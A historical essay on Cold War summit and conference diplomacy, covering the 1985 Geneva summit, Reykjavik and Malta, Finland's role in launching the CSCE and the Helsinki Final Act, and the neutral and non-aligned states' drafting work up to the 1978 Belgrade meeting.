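At the 1985 Geneva summit, each side was both host and guest on each day. On 19 November the Americans hosted the talks at Fleur d'Eau, and the Gorbachevs gave dinner at the Soviet mission. On 20 November the talks moved to the Soviet mission, and the Reagans gave dinner at the Maison de Saussure. *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva*, by Reagan's Soviet specialist Jack Matlock (1985), lists the summit's American records, which cover three private meetings, four plenary sessions and the two dinners.

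As in Helsinki in 1969, the two sides agreed to tell the press almost nothing during the talks. Reagan's spokesman said briefings would give only the length of each meeting and who attended, according to the Reagan Library's *The Meetings of President Ronald Reagan and General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev*. Reporters wrote instead about Nancy Reagan's visit to a home for drug addicts and Raisa Gorbachev's trip to a farm.

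The first private talk, with only interpreters present, was planned for fifteen minutes and lasted an hour. The main dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences in space against intercontinental missiles. Reagan insisted that it was purely defensive. Gorbachev had already answered this in his June letter, arguing that governments judge a weapon by its capabilities rather than its stated purpose. In his view, space weapons could also deliver a first strike almost instantly. He added that the ABM Treaty had made limits on offensive weapons possible, so a large missile defence would restart the arms race.

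After a heated afternoon session, Reagan suggested a walk to the boathouse by the lake, where his staff had lit a fire. The two men went on arguing about SDI, and at one point Gorbachev asked whether Reagan took the Soviets for idiots. They also talked about Hollywood films. They agreed there to meet again and supported the idea of cutting offensive nuclear weapons by half, but neither changed his position on SDI.

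Reagan also raised human rights. The two sides later agreed in their joint statement that they should resolve humanitarian cases "in a cooperative spirit" (letter in the Reagan Library files, 1985). This was a small concession, because Gorbachev had written in June that he would not negotiate about human rights in the Soviet Union.

### The joint statement and the Swiss share in it

Shultz and the new Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had begun work on a closing statement before the summit. In October American officials hoped the two would agree on its wording in Moscow in early November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shultz, Soviets Set Pre-Summit Talks*, but they did not finish it there. On the last evening in Geneva, the negotiators worked on the text on the sidelines of a reception given by the Swiss authorities, and then late into the night.

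The statement's best-known sentence is that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used the phrase in a State of the Union address, as a former American official recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016). At Geneva the Soviet leader adopted it too. The sentence publicly committed both governments to the view that neither could win such a war, though it did not limit any weapons. The leaders also agreed to speed up their arms negotiations, to study centres for reducing the risk of nuclear war, and to visit each other's countries.

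According to the National Security Archive (2005), the summit produced no major treaty, and people did not regard it as a breakthrough at the time. The Swiss foreign minister, Pierre Aubert, took a similar view in parliament that December. He thought the main benefit was psychological, because the two men had spent hours alone together and might now find each other more predictable. Unlike earlier summits, which had concluded negotiations, this one was meant to give new momentum to talks already under way.

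In the debate published as the Swiss Parliament's *Genfer Gipfel aus Schweizer Sicht* (1985), Aubert called Switzerland's role modest, "since we were not the actors". That seems right. The Swiss supplied a safe city, working telephones and arrangements orderly enough for the leaders to overrun their schedule. They did not propose the meeting, set its agenda or draft the sentence on nuclear war, and the fire in the boathouse was an American idea. Flack thought the surroundings had helped the talks, but gave most of the credit to the White House and his own mission.

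The Swiss had also offered to help carry out and verify any disarmament measures, and Furgler and Aubert repeated the offer in their separate meetings with the two delegations. The superpowers did not need this help for their 1987 agreement to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's sites.

Switzerland gained goodwill from hosting. Its ambassador in Moscow reported a wave of Soviet friendliness, and Reagan sent Furgler a letter of thanks. Franz Jaeger, the member of parliament who had called for the debate, warned that hosting could not replace membership of the United Nations, and that a popular vote against joining would badly weaken Switzerland's position at future summits. Swiss voters rejected membership by three to one in March 1986. The American-Soviet arms negotiations nevertheless stayed in Geneva, and the next summit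 went elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the vote.

### Reykjavik and Malta

At Geneva, Gorbachev had agreed to come to Washington in 1986, with Reagan to visit Moscow in 1987. In April 1986 the governments still had no date for the Washington summit, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shultz Confers With Dobrynin on ’86 Summit* (1986). The American diplomat Thomas Simons explained the difficulty in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). Gorbachev had accepted the invitation without conditions, but then found that he needed to know what the summit would achieve before he could go. He could get no guarantee of results, and a meeting in a third capital was a way out.

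On 15 September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in Iceland or London. Iceland and Britain were both NATO members, and Iceland had an American air base, so he evidently did not require neutral ground. A short working meeting in Reykjavik would not count as his promised state visit to the United States, and Iceland suited such a meeting because it had few distractions. The governments announced the meeting on 30 September, which left Iceland eleven days to prepare, compared with the more than four months Switzerland had before the 1985 Geneva summit.

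At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came closer to a sweeping agreement than at any other summit. They almost agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust", according to the History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* (2006). It failed over SDI, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory. Meeting on an ally's territory had not prevented the leaders from bargaining seriously, and a neutral host could not have removed their disagreement over SDI.

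Gorbachev finally went to Washington in December 1987 to sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Reagan went to Moscow the following spring. Such a visit could give the host a conciliatory gesture on home soil, which a meeting on neutral ground could not. In Moscow, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. With Gorbachev standing beside him, Reagan replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era". Gorbachev had urged him through private channels in March to say something like this, according to the historical study *Geneva to Moscow*.

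George Bush's first summit as president came at a better time than Reagan's, less than a month after the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. He and Gorbachev met off Malta on 2 and 3 December. Like Reykjavik, Malta was a preliminary meeting. Bush wanted an informal conversation before a full summit in Washington the next year.

The two governments planned to hold talks first on a Soviet cruiser and then on an American one, both anchored in Malta's Marsaxlokk Bay. The arrangement resembled the one in Vienna in 1961, when the talks alternated between the two countries' embassies. Malta had declared itself neutral in its constitution in 1987 and closed its shipyards to the superpowers' warships, but the cruisers only needed to anchor in the bay. A storm made it dangerous to cross between them by launch, so the leaders moved to the *Maxim Gorky*, a Soviet passenger liner in the harbour. Bush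 was staying on the American cruiser, and the waves stranded him there on the first evening, so he missed a session and dinner with Gorbachev.

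## Calling a conference: Finland and the Helsinki Final Act

The superpowers agreed between themselves to hold summits and then informed the host. Finland took on a larger task in May 1969, when it asked the governments of Europe and North America whether they wanted a conference on European security and offered to hold it in Helsinki. The Soviet Union had already proposed such a conference, and Western governments had turned it down for years. But by November 1972, 34 states had sent delegates to Helsinki to prepare the conference, and in August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed its Final Act.

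### The Budapest Appeal

Soviet leaders wanted a conference that would confirm the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in Europe. In 1954 their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a European security treaty in which the United States would have been only an observer. The Warsaw Pact called for a conference in 1965 and 1966, but attached demands that West Germany would not accept. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the West had even less reason to agree.

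On 17 March 1969 the Warsaw Pact leaders met for two hours in Budapest and appealed to all European countries for an early meeting of officials to settle the procedure and agenda of a conference. The appeal still listed requirements for European security, including the inviolability of borders and recognition of East Germany's existence, but it left out the usual attacks on West Germany and the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on the Ussuri River earlier that month, giving Moscow a reason to want calm in Europe. French diplomats suspected that Moscow also wanted Western governments to move past the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The French memorandum is the first of 104 diplomatic documents that Bürgisser and Zala collected in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* in 2026.

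With only communist backing, the proposal lacked respectability and needed a sponsor outside the Soviet bloc, and Finland was an obvious candidate, the CIA analyst Carolyn Ekedahl wrote in *"Finlandization" in Action* (1972). On 29 March the Hungarian ambassador delivered the appeal to the Finnish foreign ministry and mentioned Helsinki as a possible venue. Risto Hyvärinen, the ministry's political director, replied that the major powers should first reach a political consensus.

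On 8 April the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Kovalev, called on President Urho Kekkonen. Kovalev wanted preparations to begin at once and hoped that Finland would be willing to arrange the conference. He argued that West Germany could no longer hold out if several European countries responded favourably, as Hakkarainen recounts in *A State of Peace in Europe*, a history of West German policy on the conference.

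In an internal memorandum of 25 April, a Finnish foreign ministry official observed that governments would find it harder to argue against a preparatory meeting than against the conference itself. He also recognised that such a meeting would benefit Moscow by bringing the Soviet Union back into European politics after the invasion of Czechoslovakia and giving East Germany a voice. He recommended that Finland support the meeting only if enough neutral, NATO and Warsaw Pact states took part.

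### Finland's German problem

Finland had its own reason to respond. The Soviet Union wanted it to recognise East Germany, but West Germany had long claimed to speak for all Germans and treated such recognition as an unfriendly act. Finland had full diplomatic relations with neither German state and dealt with both through trade missions, an arrangement no other European country had. Giving way to the Soviet Union would have damaged relations with West Germany and made Finnish neutrality look less convincing.

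The conference gave Finland a reason to delay recognising East Germany, since it could argue that it had to stay impartial while preparing a meeting that both German states would attend. Jaakko Iloniemi, who later led the Finnish delegation, gave this account in an interview for Němcová's *CSCE Testimonies* (2013) and called the wish to avoid recognition the original trigger for the whole process. Max Jakobson, Finland's ambassador to the United Nations, called the initiative a diversionary move. According to Hakkarainen, nobody in the Finnish leadership expected it to lead to a conference.

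These are the recollections of Finnish officials, who had an interest in presenting the initiative as Finland's own. But the text Finland sent out in 1969 supports them, because in it the government argued that its impartiality on the German question made it a suitable host.

### The memorandum of 5 May 1969

Kekkonen and Jakobson discussed the idea over lunch on 29 April, and a government committee approved the text three days later. On 5 May Finnish diplomats began delivering it to the governments of Europe, including both German states, and to the United States and Canada. Finland said it favoured a conference and offered to host it and a preparatory meeting, if the governments concerned thought this appropriate.

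Finland kept the Soviet proposal but changed its terms. The Warsaw Pact had addressed only European countries, but Finland also wrote to the United States and Canada and wanted all governments concerned to take part. Instead of the early meeting of officials that the Warsaw Pact had requested, Finland wanted governments to consult one another first and hold a preparatory meeting only once "the necessary conditions exist". It also endorsed the Soviet view that there should be no preliminary conditions, which implied that West Germany could attend without first accepting the demands in the Budapest Appeal.

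The Finns made an obvious drafting mistake by first mentioning the Soviet approach to European governments, which encouraged Western readers to suspect that Moscow had ordered the initiative. In their instructions to embassies, Finnish officials insisted that Finland was acting independently and explained that they wanted to justify a cautious attitude to proposals that might divide the great powers.

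### The replies

Most governments replied politely. Andrei Smirnov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, called the memorandum a step in the right direction, and a British official promised to take it seriously. The Swiss were sceptical. In the more useful replies, recorded in a Finnish summary of 7 May that Bürgisser and Zala include, governments identified two obstacles to a conference.

The first issue was North American participation. The Swedish government assumed the United States had to be involved from the beginning, and the Austrians wanted an American-Soviet understanding even before a preparatory meeting. NATO's foreign ministers had already agreed in April that a conference would make sense only with the United States and Canada present. They also wanted careful preparation, a prospect of results and no preconditions. Canadian officials did not want "second class status for Canada"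 and later decided to tie their country's participation to that of the United States.

The other obstacle was East Germany. A Norwegian official pointed out that his government had no relations with it, so an invitation would cause difficulties. Officials in Paris doubted that West Germany would attend a conference with East Germany. But Hans Ruete of the West German foreign office told the Finns that Bonn would accept East German participation.

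The Pope's representative in Vienna predicted a bargain in which Moscow would accept the Americans at the conference only if the Americans accepted the East Germans. Polish officials had privately considered the same exchange in April. Moscow had softened its position by then, and its ambassador in Bonn told the West German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, that the Europeans could decide whether they wanted the United States to attend. Both the Americans and the East Germans eventually took part.

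When NATO's members discussed the Finnish memorandum on 14 May, the Scandinavians and Canadians welcomed it, but the United States, Britain, Italy, Turkey, Belgium and the Netherlands suspected that the Finns were mainly serving Soviet interests. The allies decided to answer individually, and West Germany gave no formal answer. This irritated the Soviet ambassador so much that he asked the head of Finland's trade mission in Bonn to press the West Germans for a preliminary reply and pass it on to him, which the mission head refused to do.

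The Warsaw Pact had proposed a conference without saying where or how it would meet. The Finnish memorandum provided a site and a neutral sponsor, so even the doubters now had to consider a concrete offer.

### Attendance without recognition

In February 1970 Finland appointed a travelling ambassador, Ralph Enckell, to sound out governments about the conference. On 24 November it made a second proposal, that governments instruct the heads of their missions in Helsinki to discuss the arrangements with the Finnish foreign ministry and, if they agreed, with one another.

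The Finns assured governments that taking part in the consultations would not commit them to holding a conference, and that participating at any stage would not imply recognition, under international law, of "existing political circumstances in Europe".

The second assurance was important because governments can recognise a state by their conduct as well as by a declaration. If Western governments sat down with East German delegates, others could argue that they had recognised East Germany by treating it as a state. The Finnish wording gave Western governments an answer to that argument in advance. It also covered more than East Germany, since "political circumstances" could include the post-war borders. Moscow wanted a conference to confirm those circumstances, but Finland was inviting governments to attend without confirming them.

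| | Budapest Appeal, March 1969 | Finnish memorandum, May 1969 | Finnish proposal, November 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | European countries | European countries, the United States and Canada | European countries, the United States and Canada |
| Next step | Early meeting of officials | Consultations, then a preparatory meeting | Talks with heads of mission in Helsinki |
| Existing borders and East Germany | Recognition listed among the requirements for security | No preliminary conditions | Participation implies no recognition |

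Using diplomats who already lived in Helsinki kept each government's commitment small, since none had to send a minister. The term "heads of missions" covered the German trade missions as well as embassies. Iloniemi recalled that Finnish officials called the planned gathering an "ambassadors' tea party".

The assurance protected the West's legal position, but it could not prevent East Germany from gaining prestige by attending. Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, had warned in 1968 that the West would get nothing in return. Brandt, who became chancellor in October 1969, therefore wanted to conclude West Germany's own agreements with the East before the conference met. Bonn signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970. The four powers with rights in Berlin reached an agreement on the city in September 1971, and it took effect in June 1972.

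American officials had preferred to wait until after their presidential election of 7 November 1972. The two German states initialled a treaty on their relations the next day, and on 9 November Finland invited the heads of mission to begin talks on 22 November.

### Moscow's timetable and Finland's

It is reasonable to suspect that Finland was acting for Moscow, because its 1969 memorandum followed Kovalev's visit by less than four weeks. Ekedahl found no evidence that the Soviets had applied direct pressure before the memorandum, but she did not have the Finnish records. Hakkarainen, who used archival sources and recent research, concludes that the Soviet Union pressed Finland harder than the Finnish foreign ministry would admit. He nevertheless attributes the memorandum's wording, contents and timing to the Finns.

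The following years are harder to reconcile with the idea of a Soviet agent. Ekedahl describes repeated disagreements over timing:

- In February 1970 the Soviets suggested that three countries form a group to collect proposals for a date. The Finns reportedly agreed, but by August 1972 no such group existed.
- In February 1971 the Soviets wanted a conference as soon as possible, and Kekkonen held out for a slower timetable. Afterwards he publicly rejected the idea of preliminary talks without all the invited states. The Soviet news agency TASS then warned against dragging out the preparations, an unusual reproof to Kekkonen.
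- That summer Hyvärinen promised that Finland would take no further initiative until there was a settlement on Berlin, which was NATO's condition.

Moscow could still make Finland give way in public. In January 1972 *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, suggested Vienna as a possible alternative site. After Kekkonen visited the Soviet Union the next month, the two governments issued a joint statement calling for a conference that year. Kekkonen said privately that he knew this was impossible, but that the Soviets had insisted and the matter was not important enough to object to.

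Ekedahl attributes the slow pace mainly to the West, which was in no hurry, but argues that delay also suited Finland. The Finns wanted a trade agreement with the European Community. The Soviets disliked the idea but would hesitate to veto it while they needed Finland for their conference. Ekedahl also uses this to explain the initiative of May 1969, but the Community agreed to open talks with new members only that December. The recognition problem explains the initiative better, while the trade agreement helps explain Finland's later patience. Finland signed the agreement in October 1973, after the conference had begun.

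Ekedahl wrote her study to show what Soviet influence over a Western country looked like in practice, and she described Finnish independence as limited, so her evidence of Finnish delay is more persuasive than similar claims by Finnish diplomats. Together with the Finnish documents, it suggests that Moscow prompted the initiative but could not control the terms or pace of what followed. The West German missions in Moscow and Helsinki reached a similar view within days of the memorandum, warning against seeing it only as "the extended arm of the Kremlin".

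### The seating at Dipoli

The preparatory talks opened on 22 November 1972 at Dipoli, a student union building outside Helsinki, and lasted until 8 June 1973. Many of the ambassadors had little experience of multilateral negotiations, so foreign ministries flew in specialists to help them.

The talks nearly began without West Germany. In March the Finns had offered to list both German states under G in the English alphabet, as "Germany, Federal Republic" and "Germany, Democratic Republic". In October they instead put the Federal Republic of Germany under F and the German Democratic Republic under G. Bonn objected because East Germany would then appear to represent Germany. Its partners in the European Community and NATO backed it, and on 21 November Bonn threatened to stay away.

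East Germany and the Soviet Union opposed any change to the list. But on 22 November the Soviet ambassador, Viktor Maltsev, advised East German diplomats not to endanger the talks by insisting. He also thought it unwise to appeal to practice at the United Nations, where each state could choose its own name, according to the Wilson Center's *Notes about a Conversation with the USSR's Ambassador, Comrade Malzev* (1972).

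The night before the opening, the Finns printed new name cards and reseated the delegations in French alphabetical order. Both German states now came under A, as "Allemagne, République Fédérale d'" and "Allemande, République Démocratique". This gave Bonn what it wanted. Hakkarainen regards the switch to French as a way for the hosts to save face, because the English version from March would have worked equally well. The new language changed every delegation's place, so the move looked less like a concession to West Germany. The delegations kept the French order until the final summit.

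### Baskets and rules

The delegations brought proposals on subjects ranging from borders to marriages between citizens of different countries. In January 1973 the Swiss compiled and classified them in a single document. The diplomats then sorted the subjects into four groups, which they called baskets, covering security, economic cooperation, humanitarian contacts and information, and follow-up.

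The baskets allowed governments to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Moscow cared most about borders, and Western governments wanted freer movement of people and information. Because both were on the same agenda, the West could withhold agreement on borders until it got something on movement. It also used the opening date as leverage, refusing to accept one until the preparatory talks had produced satisfactory results.

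The participants also agreed to meet as equals and outside the military alliances. This was particularly important to Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that was trying to distance itself from Moscow. Iloniemi claimed that NATO never tried to coordinate anything. But the documents in Bürgisser and Zala show that shortly before the talks NATO urged its members to adopt common positions, and that the British ambassador, Thomas Elliott, credited careful preparation in NATO and the European Community for the West's success. Allies could still work together under the rule, but each had to speak and decide for itself.

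The participating states decided by consensus, which the rules of procedure define as "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative" and submitted as "constituting an obstacle to the taking of the decision in question". To block a decision, a delegate therefore had to object openly and take responsibility for stopping it. Silence or criticism alone did not prevent a text from passing.

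The members of the European Community had prepared a common position, based largely on French drafts, in favour of consensus over voting. The rule also protected the Soviet Union, which by Elliott's reckoning could count on the regular support of only six other delegations and would have lost many votes. But it gave the neutrals more reason to speak up and persist, because any state could now block a decision. Elliott enjoyed hearing Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies, in front of their allies, against criticism from Liechtenstein. Malta made use of its veto before the talks were over.

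Finland had not yet secured the whole conference. The delegates agreed to open it in Helsinki but considered Vienna, Geneva and Lausanne for the main negotiations. Geneva had a new conference centre, and many participants already had large missions there. The West Germans also pointed out that it was closer to Bonn. The delegates settled on three stages: a ceremonial opening by foreign ministers in Helsinki, long negotiations between diplomats in Geneva, and a ceremonial concluding meeting in Helsinki.

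On 8 June 1973 the delegates approved the arrangements for the conference, set out in a document known as the Blue Book from the colour of its cover. In the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), they asked each state to tell Finland whether it would attend. Negotiators at the conference had to deal with every subject in the Blue Book and could not add others.

### The Final Act

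The foreign ministers adopted the Blue Book in Helsinki in July 1973. Diplomats then held 2,341 official meetings in Geneva from 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975, where the neutral and non-aligned states drafted many of the compromises. The leaders signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. According to Schlager Group's *Helsinki Final Act*, every European state except Albania and Andorra took part, as did the United States and Canada.

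| Basket | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Security | Ten principles for relations between states; advance notice of large military manoeuvres |
| Economic cooperation | Trade, industry, science, technology and the environment |
| Humanitarian and other fields | Family reunification, marriage between citizens of different states, travel, information, culture and education |
| Follow-up | Further meetings to review how states carry out the Final Act, beginning in Belgrade in 1977 |

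The Final Act's ten principles include respect for human rights, the self-determination of peoples, and the inviolability of frontiers, which the Soviet Union had wanted from the start. West Germany, which hoped for eventual reunification, insisted on a sentence allowing states to change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement. The signatories therefore promised not to attack existing borders but did not declare them permanent. The Soviet Union had also asked for a permanent European security organisation, which it did not get.

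The Final Act is a political agreement, not a treaty. The signatories asked Finland to send it to the United Nations but specified that it was not eligible for registration there as a treaty. No parliament had to ratify it, and a government that ignored it broke a political promise rather than a legal obligation. Roy Reeve, a British diplomat in Geneva, wrote a parody in which the participating states declare that "they are not committed to anything". The Act's lack of legal force made it difficult to enforce but easier to sign, especially for governments that would never have accepted a binding settlement of Europe's borders.

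Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told President Gerald Ford in 1974 that the United States had never wanted the conference and that the document under negotiation was meaningless. But in July 1975 West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his cabinet colleagues that the promises on human contacts, though less than Bonn had wanted, set a standard for judging states' conduct. The review meetings would provide regular occasions to apply it.

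The initiative had served its first purpose for Finland well before the signing. Finland had put off recognising East Germany until the two German states came to terms with each other, and in January 1973 it established diplomatic relations with both. At the summit two and a half years later, Kekkonen received the leaders of both alliances, many of whom had doubted Finland's neutrality. The British ambassador in Helsinki titled his report to London on the summit "Finland's Place in the Sun".

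## Drafting compromises between the blocs: the neutral and non-aligned group

Finland's invitation led to a conference, but the 35 states still had to write an agreement in Geneva. Neither alliance could outvote the other under the consensus rule, and each was reluctant to accept wording the other had proposed. The neutral and non-aligned (N+N) states supplied drafts that neither alliance had to treat as a victory for its rival.

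### How the group formed

Military questions first brought the group together. The neutrals had no seat in SALT or the MBFR talks, and the superpowers wanted to keep serious military matters out of the CSCE. By June 1974 Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus were drafting a proposal on military measures, their first as the N+N group, according to Bürgisser and Zala.

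*Keine neutralen Vermittler* (Gilde 2011), a study based on Austrian and Finnish foreign ministry files, counts nine members in the group, including Liechtenstein and San Marino. The four neutrals and Yugoslavia formed the core. Ireland was neutral too, but it belonged to the European Community and coordinated its position there.

The group had no chairman and no founding document, and the Swiss were not sure that it should exist. Three Swiss ministers and their advisers discussed the matter on 5 June 1974, when the Geneva talks were in crisis. Some wanted to keep Switzerland's autonomy and avoid forming a third bloc. Others replied that the neutral and non-aligned states already had common interests and held together better than the nine members of the European Community. They also feared that the two alliances would settle everything between themselves.

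According to the minutes, which Bürgisser and Zala publish, the group's proposals would probably match Western aims but have a better chance of being accepted by the East. The ministers did not decide on a joint initiative, but they let Rudolf Bindschedler, who led the Swiss delegation in Geneva, sound out the other delegations. Bindschedler was the jurist behind Switzerland's strict interpretation of neutrality in 1954.

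### From square brackets to an agreed text

The conference had a committee for each of the three main baskets. Hakkarainen notes that the committees had subcommittees, including five for economic cooperation. In formal sessions delegates mostly stated their positions. They worked out much of the wording in informal groups, often with an N+N diplomat as coordinator. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden had already coordinated the security chapter in this way during the preparatory talks near Helsinki.

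A coordinator began with the competing proposals and put the disputed words in square brackets. He then asked delegations privately what they could accept and circulated a non-paper, an unofficial draft. Delegations could criticise it without formally rejecting anything, and its drafters could change or withdraw it without embarrassment. Once nobody objected to a passage, the conference registered it as provisionally agreed.

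The neutrals also drew up the conference's work programmes, which determined how much time each subject received and whether delegates discussed it in a small committee or before the full conference.

The drafters could not remove some brackets by rewording, because one side wanted no text on the subject. In those cases they looked for a package deal that paired the unwelcome sentence with a concession in another basket.

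### The package of July 1974

In the spring of 1974 the negotiators were stuck on Basket III, which covered humanitarian contacts and information. Western governments wanted commitments to let divided families reunite and to make foreign news easier to obtain. The Soviet Union wanted all such commitments to be subject to each state's "laws and customs", which would have let a government promise to reunite families and still refuse applications under its own emigration rules.

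The superpowers had been discussing a compromise on the preamble to Basket III since at least April. The Americans proposed that it refer to the principles in Basket I instead of to national laws. According to a note by the Office of the Historian, they suggested that the Soviet Union or one of its allies present the text, while the United States made a "major effort" to persuade its own allies. The State Department's *Basket III, May–December 1974* records that in May two of Kissinger's advisers recommended telling Dobrynin that the United States could not "deliver" those allies.

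Finland presented the text instead. According to Gilde, who cites earlier research, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had negotiated it, and the Soviet embassy in Helsinki passed it to President Kekkonen, who had his delegation introduce it as a Finnish document. The Finnish text added a phrase about complying with laws to the principle of non-intervention in internal affairs. A reference in Basket III to the principles would therefore have brought national laws back in indirectly.

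The nine Community members thought it was too early for such a compromise and resented that the Finns had not consulted them. Turkish diplomats assumed that Moscow was behind the Finnish proposal. At two NATO meetings the American representative cautiously asked whether it might be a solution, according to a Turkish telegram of 28 June in Bürgisser and Zala. The Turks evidently did not know that the United States had helped to write it.

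Meanwhile, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1974), dated 22 June, the State Department told the delegation to encourage the Soviets to move the Finnish paragraph from the principle of non-intervention to that of sovereign equality. Under non-intervention, a government could have used the paragraph to dismiss any question about its treatment of its citizens as interference, whereas under sovereign equality the paragraph did little more than confirm that states make their own laws.

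At the end of July the N+N states presented a package that both sides accepted. Its main elements appear in three places in the Final Act.

| Place in the Final Act | What the states agreed | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| First principle, sovereign equality | Each state may determine its own laws and regulations | The East |
| Tenth principle, fulfilment of obligations | In using this right, states will conform with their obligations under international law | The West |
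| Preamble to Basket III | Humanitarian cooperation will respect all the principles | Both, since the principles include non-intervention and human rights |

Suppose a Soviet woman married to a Swede applied to leave the country and an official refused, citing Soviet regulations. If the Final Act had made its promises subject to "laws and customs", Swedish diplomats could have cited little in it in reply. Under the package, they could answer that Soviet regulations had to conform with Soviet obligations, including a United Nations covenant, ratified by Moscow in 1973, that recognises the right to leave any country. The Soviet government could still refuse, since the covenant permits some restrictions, but it would have to defend the regulation itself.

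The package contained no commitments on families. Those came later, after Italian diplomats noticed the Soviet position softening in October. In December the head of the Canadian delegation, Thomas Delworth, called the family reunification text the "greatest single achievement to date". He credited months of Western persistence and Soviet concessions around Brezhnev's summits with the American and French presidents. The N+N group balanced a superpower text that the West Europeans had refused and presented it without the suspicion that surrounded the Finnish version, but it had not invented the package's basic idea.

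### The members' own military aims

Confidence-building measures are promises to inform other states about military activities, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack. They appealed to countries that had no allies to warn or defend them. Gilde credits the N+N states' interest with getting a document on such measures into the Final Act.

The early results were modest. In June 1974 the Swiss ministers heard that the measures under discussion were "so benign as to seem laughable". The Soviet Union was offering ten days' notice of exercises within 100 kilometres of a border, and only to the countries concerned. In the Final Act the states agreed to give all participants 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. On Soviet territory the requirement applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. States could invite foreign observers but did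 not have to.

### Belgrade and the dashes

The first follow-up meeting took place in Belgrade. By 1977 groups in Moscow and Prague were citing the Final Act against their own governments, and the new American president, Jimmy Carter, had made human rights central to his policy. The Soviet Union's main aim in Belgrade was therefore to limit the damage.

Delegates met on 15 June 1977 to settle the dates, agenda and organisation of the main meeting. Britain and the United States proposed separate agenda items for reviewing how states had carried out the Final Act, discussing new proposals and arranging further meetings. This would have guaranteed Western delegations time to criticise Soviet conduct. The Soviet Union proposed a single item, copied word for word from the Final Act, that combined the review with a discussion of future cooperation. Its delegates could then have kept turning the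 debate to the future.

The N+N states tried to satisfy both sides by keeping the wording of the Final Act but using dashes to divide it into two paragraphs, one about the past and one about the future. The Soviet delegation refused the dashes. Over lunch on 1 July its head, Yuli Vorontsov, told Austrian diplomats that he could accept two paragraphs without the dashes. In return he would agree to the committees that Austria wanted for detailed work on each basket. The Americans then insisted on the dashes, although by this time they had no support even within NATO.

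For several weeks the neutrals ran the negotiations. Franz Ceska, the head of the Austrian delegation, reported to Vienna that NATO members were checking with the neutrals before making proposals, to avoid disrupting their plans. In mid-July the group formally submitted a draft covering the agenda, organisation and length of the meeting.

The length of the meeting was the hardest point to settle. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed closing date, which would have let it wait until time ran out. Most Western, neutral and non-aligned states wanted the meeting to continue until it had produced a concluding document and arranged the next one.

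The Swiss diplomat Edouard Brunner explored a compromise on his own and assured the other N+N delegations that it had support. When they presented the text on 26 July, they found that nobody had agreed to it. Brunner had apparently shown each side only the parts it would like. Ceska reported that the assembled "puzzle" caused general surprise.

Gilde dates the end of the group's influence on the preparatory talks to that day. The head of the Spanish delegation took over as informal coordinator, and direct talks between East and West settled the remaining issues. The outcome of 5 August was still close to what the N+N and Western states had wanted. It named target dates, but the chairman stated for the record that the meeting would not end without a concluding document and a date and place for the next meeting.

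### The draft of 1 February 1978

The main meeting opened on 4 October 1977. Nearly every N+N state had brought projects of its own:

- Austria wanted meetings on energy and transport, favourites of Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. Other delegations disliked their resemblance to proposals by Brezhnev.
- Switzerland wanted a system for settling disputes and better working conditions for journalists.
- Finland hoped to host an environmental conference that Brezhnev had suggested.
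- Cyprus wanted the concluding document to refer to the Turkish occupation of its north.
- Yugoslavia, as host, wanted to avoid a failed conference associated with its capital.

The members agreed most easily on military matters. In October most of them proposed that states also announce smaller manoeuvres and troop movements, and publish their military budgets. NATO governments had some doubts, and the Soviet Union refused to negotiate in Belgrade on any confidence-building measures.

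On 9 December the group introduced a draft of the political part of the concluding document. Finland had delayed it with a last-minute proposal to praise the state of East-West relations, which the Austrians found so unrealistic that they suspected a great power had prompted it. The drafters borrowed the passage on human rights from a joint declaration that Brezhnev had signed with France that June, which made it awkward for Soviet delegates to object. Western delegations praised the draft, and the Soviet Union accepted it as a basis for negotiation.

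The Soviet position hardened over Christmas. On 17 January 1978 Vorontsov presented a short text with no assessment of how states had carried out the Final Act and almost no new commitments. When the American delegate Arthur Goldberg pointed out that some Soviet allies wanted more, Vorontsov replied, "If we lead, they follow."

The N+N group answered on 1 February with a 16-page non-paper. It covered nearly every subject in the Final Act and included the members' own proposals on military measures and their most important national projects. NATO members welcomed it in principle but regretted the lack of a separate reference to human rights. Vorontsov rejected the sections on military questions, human contacts and information, but agreed to discuss the paper. Four informal groups began work on 6 February under Swiss, Yugoslav, Finnish and Austrian coordinators.

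Two days later Vorontsov told a Finnish delegate, Keijo Korhonen, that the neutrals had taken the West's side. He said Moscow would not accept even a list of the ten principles of the Final Act, because one of them was respect for human rights and the Americans would use it to make new accusations. "We are not mad, we will not be deceived, we are not children," he said. On 15 February he withdrew from the talks on Basket III.

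France circulated its own, shorter draft the same day. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who faced parliamentary elections in March, wanted a diplomatic success and went ahead although the other Community foreign ministers had rejected the idea. The N+N paper had been a middle position, but next to a French text that conceded more, it looked like the West's maximum demand. A more ambitious draft from the other NATO members might have restored the balance, but they did not agree on one until 21 February.

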